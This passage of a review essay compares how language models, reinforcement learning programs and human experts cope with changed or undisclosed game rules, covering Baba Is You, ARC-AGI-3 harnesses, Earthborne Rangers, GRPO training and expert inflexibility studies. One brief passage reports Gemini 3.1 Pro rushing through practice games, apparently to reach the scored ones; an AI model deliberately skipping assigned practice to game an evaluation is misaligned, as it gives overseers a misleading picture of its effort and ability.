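A clearer conflict arose by accident in a trading game called *farmers*. A player who buys or grows an item normally loses any goods of a different type, but the written description left those rules out. The game still works without them, so the description in effect defines a variant of the intended game. When the two Gemini models simulated this version, they applied the missing rules anyway. But when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out exactly these omissions.

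GPT-4 had similarly placed every piece correctly but misjudged the openings. In both cases, the model could state what was different about the game but didn't act on it. Filling a gap from general knowledge is often useful, but it's a mistake when the omission is itself the rule. The paper doesn't report how often this happened in *farmers*, though, and nobody had told the models that the omission was deliberate. A sentence saying so might have prevented the mistake.

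### Changing the rules by moving words

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are written on the board in blocks of text that the player can push around. While the words WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row, walls block the way. If the player pushes STOP out of line, the walls remain but the player can walk through them. The player controls whatever object IS YOU, and finishes the level when that object touches one that IS WIN or is itself WIN.

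The rule changes in Baba Is You are announced as plainly as possible, but a player can't rely on what walls or flags usually do. Unlike the swapped chess pieces, these changes are moves within the game, and its higher rule, that words in a row make a rule, always holds. A player therefore has to plan rule changes as well as follow them.

van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, gave 14 short levels to six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two versions of OLMo 2. Each level was a grid of characters. The simplest prompt explained the mechanics, a longer one added the rules currently in force, and the longest also described the possible actions. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning and marked four steps separately: describing the level, stating the problem, proposing a solution and listing the actions.

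GPT-4o made the fewest errors, but it often proposed a sensible solution and then listed actions that didn't carry it out. In two levels, it suggested breaking rules that the player couldn't break. The smaller models often proposed replacing a rule instead of simply removing it. Gemini 1.5 Flash found one unexpected solution. It formed LAVA IS MELT to remove the lava in its way, and then formed BABA IS WIN. The player controls Baba, so this ends the level at once, with no need to reach a flag.

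Van Wetten and colleagues conclude that language models still have difficulty reasoning about changing rules. Their results only partly support this, because many errors occurred before the models could reason about the rules. A model must first recognize that a rule such as WALL IS STOP is in force, but the smaller models misread the grid itself, and with the simplest prompt even GPT-4o had trouble finding rules written from top to bottom.

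The researchers also trained Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B further, on 10,500 general logic problems, 289 questions about the game and 15 levels with solutions. The models got better at analysing levels but not significantly better at solving them, which isn't surprising given that they had only 15 solved levels to learn from.

The paper misleadingly describes GPT-4o as a state-of-the-art reasoning model. OpenAI released it in May 2024, before o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The study therefore includes no models of the kind that did best on the disguised games.

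### Recall or reasoning at the time of play

One reading of these results is that the models' knowledge of the usual game keeps interfering. GPT-4 could describe a board but couldn't use it, and the Gemini models added back usual rules that a description had left out. The chess results of Pleiss and colleagues also fit this reading, although their tests varied only the familiarity of the position and didn't disguise the game or change its rules. When the pieces were placed randomly, the GPT models that used little or no reasoning chose no better than a random player, even when the researchers counted only their legal moves.

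The other interpretation is that reasoning during play has largely overcome the problem. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves on the same random boards, and switching to tic-tac-toe with numbers barely affected most of the small models.

Language models generate more text when a game or position is unfamiliar. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a familiar chess position and about 17,000 on a random one. The models that played tic-tac-toe also wrote more per move as the disguises got harder. OpenAI Five needed weeks of training to adapt to a change, but afterward its moves took no more computation than before. A language model needs no retraining, but it has to generate the extra text on every move.

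The second reading seems right about disguises, at least for the stronger models. It's less certain for rule changes, because the recent successes come from games that kept their familiar rules under another name or in an odd position. The clearest measurement of how a model handles an announced change to a famous game still comes from GPT-4, which is more than three years old. A recent reasoning model might well judge the swapped openings almost perfectly, but its skill at disguised tic-tac-toe doesn't show that it would.

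Combining the two manipulations would be a better test. Researchers could tell a model that three in a row now loses, then present the game once on the usual tic-tac-toe grid and once as the game of claiming numbers. The two versions are equally hard in principle. If knowledge of the usual game interferes, the model should do worse on the grid version, because the grid is more closely associated with the old goal.

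## Games whose rules the player has to discover

The language models that misjudged the swapped chessboard were given the new rule in writing. Someone starting an unfamiliar video game often gets no rules and has to play to find out what the buttons do, what causes harm and what counts as winning. In 2026, the New York University computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that current AI systems can't do this. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their paper as predicting "almost certain failure" when a language model plays a game it has not seen before.

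### The claim and the proposed test

Togelius and colleagues find a different weakness in each kind of program. Reinforcement learning overfits to the game it practised, as the Atari experiments showed. Search needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide at scale. Language models learned from text rather than from sequences of game states and actions. When one plays a well-known game, it usually relies on software that people wrote for that game to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out the moves. NYU Tandon reports that performance drops sharply without that software.

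The paper makes an exception for computer programming, which it treats as a kind of game that has clear rules and quick feedback and that companies have trained their models on extensively.

They propose a test in which a system must win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without earlier training on any of them. The system would get only as much playing time as a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours per game. They write that researchers are "not even seriously attempting" this.

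Popular Science illustrates the gap between AI and human players with a reinforcement learning program that needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game. A person usually works out a new game's mechanics in under ten hours, so the gap in playing time is roughly fourfold. The key press count is so high because the program pressed about 30 keys a second.

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. Togelius and colleagues write that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense", so a person who has never played a particular game may still guess that a ladder is for climbing. Their test would therefore measure what a player already knows as well as how fast it learns. That may be the right thing to measure when comparing AI systems with people in practice, but it's less suitable for finding out whether a system can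 learn.

The evidence for "almost certain failure" comes mostly from older models. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, tested the small model GPT-4o-mini on 540 levels from 118 arcade-style games, and it failed most of them. In NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of the language models he had tried, "They absolutely suck. All of them." *AI GameStore* (2026) comes closer to the proposed test, with 100 games based on the App Store and Steam charts. The best models scored under 10% of the human average on most of these games, but the results are from February 2026 and predate the models that did best later that year.

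There is at least one counterexample. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a recording of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But this is a single recorded win, and the game is a sequel, so the model may have read a great deal about its predecessor.

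### Small games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to remove most of that prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of general reasoning, released it in March 2026. It contains 135 small turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to experiment to find out what each action does. A language model receives each screen as text, along with the number of the current level.

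The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system in *a* actions, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needed 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of the person's actions to the system's discourages trying everything. Later levels count for more because they require a deeper understanding of the game. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so the score measures how much experience a player needs, however long it computes between moves.

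The same score can come from different kinds of performance. A system could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or by matching the person on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failing all the others.

The human figures also need some care. Every game had people who solved it, but the average person did not score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, *h* was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, so most testers would have fallen short of it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead defines the human baseline as the median among the players who completed the level. That is easier to beat, although it leaves out everyone who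 gave up. If the scoring changed too, the earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable, but no such change could explain a rise this large:

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

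### What a model remembers between moves

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each screen and passes the action the model chooses back to the game. It also determines what the model can still see of its earlier work, which differs between the last two columns of the table.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two causes in the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a list of past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so in long games the model could no longer use the earliest evidence.

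OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the old record and carries on from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. (Headlines compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two figures come from different sets of games. Sol's 13.3% on the public games corresponds to 7.8% on the official set.)

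ARC Prize ran both versions itself for GPT-6 Astra. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the Provider Adapter preserved its reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting. Scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness they ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. More reasoning evidently made up for some of the lost memory, though this doesn't explain why Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, about twice its score at low effort.

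The Standard harness is the better basis for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it keeps a model's thoughts from one move to the next, and the human testers could remember theirs.

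TNW's headline goes too far, however. Very similar memory features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. Most of the gap between that and 99.9% must therefore come from the model, unless the official games are much easier than the public ones, and Sol's scores suggest they are harder.

The features also contain no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet makes that distinction, accepting general settings that are open to every customer but rejecting software custom-made for the benchmark. An earlier experiment with Duke University shows the problem with custom software. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Barney Pell had made the same complaint about chess programs.

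### How Astra learns a game

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline came from roughly 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize reports that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

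Astra's notes help explain this. They record where the objects are, which control does what, and the order of the next few steps, in a compact shorthand that the model made up as it went along. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In one maze game with guards and patrols, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It later added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

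This is the method of the Monopoly agents that repaired their own rules, except that nobody gave Astra the rules to start with. The model writes a simulator from what it has observed and then searches with it. Togelius and colleagues counted programming as the one game that AI had mastered, and considered it a special case. It turns out to be useful for learning other games, at least when they are simple enough to write down as a short program. (The human testers had no such tools, so their results are comparable only with those of the harnesses without code.)

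Part of Astra's speed may come from having seen similar games. The benchmark became public in March 2026, so companies could have trained later models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5 and gives some evidence from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have guessed them from experience. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. This pattern is what we would expect if a model had learned what such games are usually like, but the lower score comes from only one game, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

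ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model forms a strategy for a new game, but a player whose familiar game has changed must first give up a strategy that used to work. The benchmark's games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result. A single failed prediction therefore proves that the player's idea of the rules is wrong, whereas real-world evidence is seldom so clear.

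### Thirty games and no progress

The human testers of ARC-AGI-3 got through about nine games in 90 minutes. The research organisation Epoch AI wanted a game that takes much longer to master, so it chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), language models played the game's opening section 10 or 30 times in a row. A person takes two to four hours to play that section once. The models received the rulebook, a list of all the cards and the map, so they only had to discover how to play well. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of the games would count and encouraged them to take notes.

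GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement over 30 games. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models started higher and did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but they learned no faster.

Much of the trouble came from the damage rule in Earthborne Rangers. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck instead of reducing a character's health as it does in many games, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards.

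| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models often pursued an objective while an enemy they could have neutralised kept damaging them. They might have learned this from games in which losing some health matters little. But Epoch didn't test this explanation, and the models may instead be bad at planning with cards.

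The models also experimented too little. Before each game, a player builds a deck, and the strongest deck can score about twice as much as the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles). Because 24 of the 30 games were for practice, a player could try most of these types, but the models kept returning to a few. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended games 21 to 24 as fast as it could, apparently to reach the games that counted.

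Epoch then gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models gained between 2 and 3.5 objectives, which Epoch called modest for what was essentially the answer key. Epoch has since added a note that a better guide, with more specific steps, has a larger effect. This changes the interpretation somewhat, because the more a model gains from someone else's advice, the more its problem lies in working out that advice from its own games.

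The human comparison in "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice" is weaker than the title might suggest. The expert score comes from one person's memory of a recent game, and Epoch's figure for beginners, 0 to 8 objectives, is a rough guess. Epoch says that mastering the game can take dozens of attempts, so some people might not improve much in ten either. The models also predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they used a simple harness. The simple harness is a reason for caution because two memory settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol, although Epoch found no significant difference in informal trials with more elaborate harnesses.

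### How many failures prove that a rule has changed?

In a game with chance or hidden information, a player who sees something unexpected has to decide whether it was bad luck or a new rule. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which this question has an exact answer.

A locked chest blocks the exit of a room, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and jams otherwise, and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same under both rules.

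Imagine 1,000 such games. The rule has changed in 50 of them and is normal in 950. The first try with the key fails in all 50 changed games and, by bad luck, in 190 normal ones. Among the 240 players who have seen one failure, 50 face a changed rule, or 21%. A second failure leaves the same 50 and only 38 normal games, which makes 57%. After a third, about 8 normal games remain, and the figure is 87%. In general, if a rule changes with probability *ν* and the key jams 20% of the time, then after *k* failures the probability of a change is

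π(*k*) = *ν* / [*ν* + (1 − *ν*) 0.2ᵏ]

If a player has one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key wins with probability 0.8 (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice when π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The best player therefore tries the key twice before switching. Switching after one failure would look flexible, but it would be wrong about four times in five. If the rule changed in 30% of games, one failure would raise π to 68%, and switching at once would be right.

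The same reasoning applies to detecting rule changes in Monopoly. An agent that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but loses games in the meantime. How long it should wait depends on how often the rules change, which the agent cannot know in most tests.

### When training teaches a model to switch

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written records of such games, with many pairs of obstacle and tool. A scripted player produced the records, switching tools after each failure with exactly the probability π(*k*). The trained models switched with nearly the same probabilities. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, they assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

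The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving the room in time. After this training, the models chose the better tool more often, even though the key usually works and most rewarded games were therefore won with it, which could have taught them to keep trying the key. They chose the hammer less often after one failure, when trying the key again is better (10%, down from 22%), and more often after two (77%, up from 56%). For a rule that changes 30% of the time, their use of the hammer after the first failure rose from 67% to 84%. The models' choices no longer matched the true probabilities, but they won more often.

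Training no longer taught the switch when timely switches were too rare in the written records. The researchers replaced most of the scripted players with ones that kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late for switching to help. When the records showed the hammer in 1 in 23 decisions made after two failures, up to nine in ten training runs still learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training lowered the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

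The training method explains why. It's called GRPO, and companies use versions of it on full-sized language models:

1. The model plays a group of attempts at the same chest. Each attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
2. The program subtracts the group's average from each result. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other three get −0.25.
3. The program makes the actions in attempts with a positive number more likely and those in attempts with a negative number less likely.

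If the chest has changed and nobody in the group uses the hammer in time, every attempt fails. Each attempt then scores 0, the same as the group average, so the model learns nothing from them. On a normal chest, some attempts succeed with the key and others fail, so training makes the model more likely to use the key. This makes it increasingly likely to try the key on changed chests too, because no attempt with the hammer has succeeded.

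Whether a run learns to switch therefore depends on how many groups contain at least one win with the new tool, which the researchers could estimate before training began. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch; with about 35, half did; and with about 80, nine in ten did.

This also explains why group size mattered. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, but only 1 of 10 did with the same number of attempts in groups of 256. Groups of 256 cover just 400 chests, of which about 20 have changed, so the run can't reach 35 successful groups however often the hammer works. When the same 400 chests appeared eight times each, all ten runs learned. More attempts also helped. With four to eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions.

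In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine tested obstacles or none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during this training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something general, such as "if the usual tool keeps failing, try the other one". This is more useful than learning the new rule for a single chest, because it would still work after the next change. It was unusually easy to learn here, since every obstacle had exactly two tools and every change followed the same pattern.

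It is uncertain whether full-sized models also become stubborn in this way. The largest model in these experiments had 85 million weights, about half as many as OpenAI Five, and the figure of 35 groups applies only to this game and training method. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mention two studies of larger models that point towards stubbornness. In a 2025 study, reasoning models ignored explicit instructions and followed familiar patterns. In a 2026 study, researchers gave Baba Is You rules that contradict everyday physics, and the language models kept acting on the familiar rules. Neither study compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The chest researchers made a first comparison across training stages with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and found that later stages had made it readier to switch after a failure. They could not repeat the reinforcement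 learning experiment on it because it could not yet play whole games reliably.

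## Do human players adapt at once?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether people adapt at once when a game's rules change, although those who say that programs break usually also say that people simply play on. Players of the race game made many errors at first under the new limit, and beginners in the Atari study got worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. But those people had practised for an hour or so at most, whereas the closest human counterpart to a championship program is an expert who has spent years playing under one set of rules.

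### Bridge with altered rules

The psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg studied such experts in a 1989 chapter, "Expertise and Intelligent Thinking: When Is It Worse to Know Better?" In bridge, two pairs of players first bid to decide which suit will be trumps and how many tricks one side must win. They then play 13 tricks of four cards each. The winner of each trick leads, or plays first, in the next.

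Experts and novices played against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only appearances, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change gave the lead to whoever had played the lowest card in the last trick. According to Sternberg's later descriptions, the new names hurt both groups' play slightly and briefly, while the new lead rule hurt the experts more than the novices at first, though the experts eventually recovered.

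The lead matters so much to an expert because strong players plan several tricks ahead and often win one mainly to lead a particular suit next. Under the altered rule, winning a trick with a high card usually gives the lead to somebody else, so the plan fails even though every card in it is legal. A novice who takes each trick as it comes has no such plan to disrupt.

Later writers describe the results differently. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), report that deep changes hurt experts more than novices, changes in appearance hurt novices more, and experts still played the altered game better. Kilov, in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2020), writes that experts generally suffered more from any rule change, but doesn't mention that they still played better. Wiley, in *Expertise as mental set* (1998), says the new version changed the bidding.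 These writers may have different experiments in mind, since they cite different publications. Kilov's source is Sternberg and Frensch's 1992 chapter *On Being an Expert*.

How to interpret the study depends heavily on whether the experts stayed ahead. Suppose an expert's score falls from 80 to 65 and a novice's from 40 to 35. The expert has lost more, both in points and as a percentage, but still scores nearly twice as high. Experts can also lose more because they start with higher scores, whereas a poor player, like the weaker language models on the swapped chessboard, starts with a score too low to fall much.

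Bilalić and colleagues also object that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. If so, the study provides little evidence about whether experts are flexible within their own field. But by the same reasoning, a chess network that plays Horde badly would not be failing at chess. Kilov defines a field of expertise by the situations its rules allow, but adds that not every rule change creates a new field, because the rules of chess have changed over time. That seems right, and it means there is no sharp line between a variant and a new game, for people or for programs.

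A 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues found a similar effect outside games. Accountants read about a tax law that disqualified some standard business deductions, and the experts were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. The experts had just read about the law, so being told of a new rule does not guarantee that a person will act on it. GPT-4 had the same trouble with the swapped knights and bishops.

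### A familiar solution that hides a better one

One source of this trouble is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from noticing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure 100 by filling the largest, pouring off 21, and then pouring off 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, Luchins asked people to measure 20 with jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is shorter. Over 80% of people kept using the long method.

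Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method solves. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. About 64% of people who had practised the long method for a few minutes failed to solve it, compared with 5% of those who had not practised it.

Pertti Saariluoma tested the same idea with chess players in 1990. The familiar method was the smothered mate, in which a knight checks a king that its own pieces have boxed in. After four problems with this solution, 10 of 12 players missed two shorter wins in the next problem. They then practised one of the shorter wins, returned to the problem, and found only the win they had practised.

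In another of his experiments, six players solved problems that had both a familiar solution and a better one. They gave the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one only 11% of the time. Another six players saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the better solution 69% of the time, so it was not too difficult for players of this strength. The difference is large, though the groups were very small.

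Bilalić and colleagues tested how the effect depends on skill. When a familiar solution was on the board, experts solved problems only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. That is a gap of about 600 points on the usual chess rating scale (a standard deviation is roughly 200), large enough that the stronger player would expect to score 97% in a match. But the effect was weaker in stronger experts, so the results don't support the common idea that people become steadily more rigid as they learn more.

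Theories of skill had disagreed about whether expertise makes it harder to adapt to a rule change. In Gordon Logan's account of practice, a person starts with a slow general method and stores each solution in memory. The person then uses whichever produces an answer first, calculation or memory, and memory is faster more often as stored examples accumulate. After a rule change, memory would still be faster, but its answer would be outdated. Other researchers, including Gobet, argue that experts store finer distinctions and more alternative responses than weaker players, which should make them less likely to get stuck on a familiar answer. The chess results suggest that both processes occur and that the second has more influence among the strongest players.

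These experiments didn't change the rules of chess, but the effect should matter most when a rule change adds an option and leaves the old ones working. Bilalić and colleagues point out that people usually notice when an old method fails, because their results suffer. They get no such warning while the method still produces acceptable answers. Balloch's programs faced this problem when the lava became safe, since their old route still reached the goal. A chess master whose pawns could now step sideways might likewise play sound standard chess for some time and overlook many of the new moves.

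Some expert skill doesn't carry over to situations that look unfamiliar. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but Kilov recounts that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. This partly resembles how language models did badly on random boards, though the human result concerns memory rather than choice of move. In a 2002 study by Sims and Mayer, strong Tetris players were better than weak ones at mentally rotating Tetris shapes but not other shapes.

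### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Experts can be slow to adapt, yet ordinary people often pick up a changed video game within minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) looked for an explanation in what people know before they start. They built a small platform game with ladders, enemies, a key and a door, then made versions that removed one kind of clue at a time.

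Some versions of the game replaced the familiar pictures with plain coloured blocks or gave objects misleading pictures, so players could no longer tell a reward from a danger by looking. Others hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made objects of the same kind look different. Another version changed how the character climbs a ladder. People finished the original game in about two minutes but needed more than twenty without the visual clues.

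Most of these versions had the same layout and rules as the original, so players took longer almost entirely because they could no longer use what they already knew. A person who sees something that looks like a ladder knows where it leads and which key to press. If the ladder looks like every other block, they have to learn this by trial and error, as a program with random weights does from the start. The researchers found that general assumptions, such as that the world consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than recognising a particular picture.

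None of these players had mastered the ordinary game before seeing an altered one, so the experiment measures how fast people learn a game, not how fast they adjust to a change. The experiment is still relevant to adaptation because a typical rule change leaves these general assumptions intact. When the cars in Freeway stop, a person still recognizes the cars and the road, and can work out what to do without practice.

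People rely on earlier knowledge in picture puzzles too. In a Bongard problem, a person sees two groups of six drawings and has to state what separates them. Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) give success rates for three such problems in *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* Only 36% of people noticed that every shape in one group narrowed in the middle. 76% could separate threes from fours, shown as lines, corners or separate shapes, and over 95% could separate triangles from circles.

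The narrowing should be the easiest of the three if only geometry mattered, because a short calculation on the outline detects it. The drawings of circles share no simple visual feature. Bier and colleagues argue that people solve the last two easily because they already have the categories "three", "triangle" and "circle", often from learning to speak, and only need to try them out. On this view, people find a new rule quickly when it is made of concepts they already have.

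### Changing one part of a causal model

Prior knowledge explains why people start well but not how they revise what they know. The leading explanation for how they revise is that they hold a causal model of the game, which describes the kinds of object in it and how they affect each other. When something unexpected happens, they correct the part of the model that failed and keep the rest.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a program in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. The program, called EMPA, describes each game as a short set of rules covering how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. It learns roughly as follows:

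1. It watches the objects and gives each possible rule a probability, which rises or falls according to how well the rule predicts what happens next.
2. It seeks out contacts it has not yet seen, such as touching an unfamiliar object, because these are the most informative.
3. It runs the most probable rules as an internal simulation and searches for a series of actions that wins.

Suppose keys open doors in a game, and water that was harmless becomes deadly. In a model of this kind, one line changes, from "touching water does nothing" to "touching water kills the player". The lines about keys and doors stay the same, and the next search finds a route around the water. A network like DQN has no such line to correct, and the new danger makes many of its estimates wrong at once.

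On 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people did, usually within minutes of play, while deep reinforcement learning programs needed far more experience. EMPA also explored the games in ways similar to human players. These results are good evidence that a causal model is enough to produce human learning speed, but weaker evidence that people use one, since different methods can produce similar behaviour.

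EMPA also started with a considerable advantage. It received a list of objects instead of a picture, and its theories used the same kind of terms that defined the games, so the correct rules were always among the possibilities. The researchers meant this to represent what people already know about objects and goals. People face a wider range of possibilities, but Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that human players also depend on the game being close to what they expect.

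The causal model also doesn't fit every human result. The race players knew the new rules and still made errors, so a correct model of the rules was not enough. The bridge experts presumably understood at once who would lead the next trick, but they took longer to replace the plans they had built on the old rule. A player can update one rule in a model immediately but then has to work out the consequences of the change, and an expert has far more old consequences to discard.

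### People and algorithms with the same hidden rules

Few experiments give people and learning programs the same task. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) did so with a board of 36 squares that holds coloured shapes and has a bucket at each corner. The player must put every piece into a bucket, but a hidden rule determines which buckets accept it. A rejected piece returns to its place, so each attempt reveals something about the rule.

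Under each of the four basic rules, a random attempt succeeds one time in four. About 25 people recruited online played each rule for three to seven boards. The researchers took ten correct moves in a row as a sign that a person had understood the rule, since that happens by luck about once in a million tries. Two reinforcement learning algorithms started with random weights. A version of DQN played 4,000 boards in each run, and an older method called REINFORCE played 60,000.

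| Rule | Where pieces go | Order of difficulty for both algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrant | the bucket nearest the piece | easiest |
| Alternating | bottom left, then top right, and so on | second |
| Clockwise | the next bucket clockwise each time | third |
| Shape | one bucket for each shape | hardest |

People found all four rules about equally hard. Only one of the six pairs of rules, quadrant and alternating, clearly differed in difficulty for people, whereas all six pairs did for both algorithms. With 25 people per rule, however, the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

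The algorithms' trouble with shapes also came partly from how the researchers encoded the board. Stars in different squares were unrelated inputs, so an algorithm had to learn about stars separately in each square. People could see at a glance that the stars were the same. This visual similarity was one of the clues that Dubey and colleagues removed from the game they gave their players.

The researchers then loosened the rules. In one version of the clockwise rule, every second move could go into any bucket. Any strategy that works under the strict rule also works under the loose one, and a lucky run of ten correct moves becomes about a thousand times more likely. Both algorithms learned the loose version faster than the strict one, but people learned it more slowly. People were also slower to learn the other loosened sequences. Loosening the shape and quadrant rules made no clear difference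 for people.

Pulick and colleagues suggest that people learn partly by ruling out ideas. Under the strict rule, the game soon rejects a move based on a wrong idea. Under the loose rule, it accepts half of all moves whatever the player does, so the player can hold a wrong idea for much longer. If this is right, a rule change that makes a game more permissive could be harder for people to work out than one that forbids something, even though it makes the game easier to play.

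### Getting better with practice

People may also adapt well because they learn more from each game. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) followed 32 students who each played one of three games at least 11 times and had not played it recently. The games were Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. In all three, the obvious move is often a poor one. For example, beginners at Othello like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

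The study measures how far players move beyond such habits. A solver or search program gives every legal move *x* a value *V*(*x*), which the researchers convert into a share

*P*(*x*) = exp(*V*(*x*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*V*(*y*)/*τ*)

where the sum covers all legal moves *y* and *τ* sets how sharply the shares favour the best move. A player's score is the average of *P*(chosen move) − *P*(obvious move). If three moves have values of 2, 1 and 0 and *τ* is 1, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. When the obvious move is the worst, a player who picks the best one scores 0.58 for that turn, and one who picks the obvious move scores 0.

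The typical student improved on this measure within the first ten games. In Four in a Row, all 12 players agreed with the solver more often in their last three games than in their first three. In CircleCat, all nine got better at closing off the cat's exits. One of the Othello measures, keeping more moves available than the opponent, improved for only seven of 11 players, which would happen by luck about a quarter of the time.

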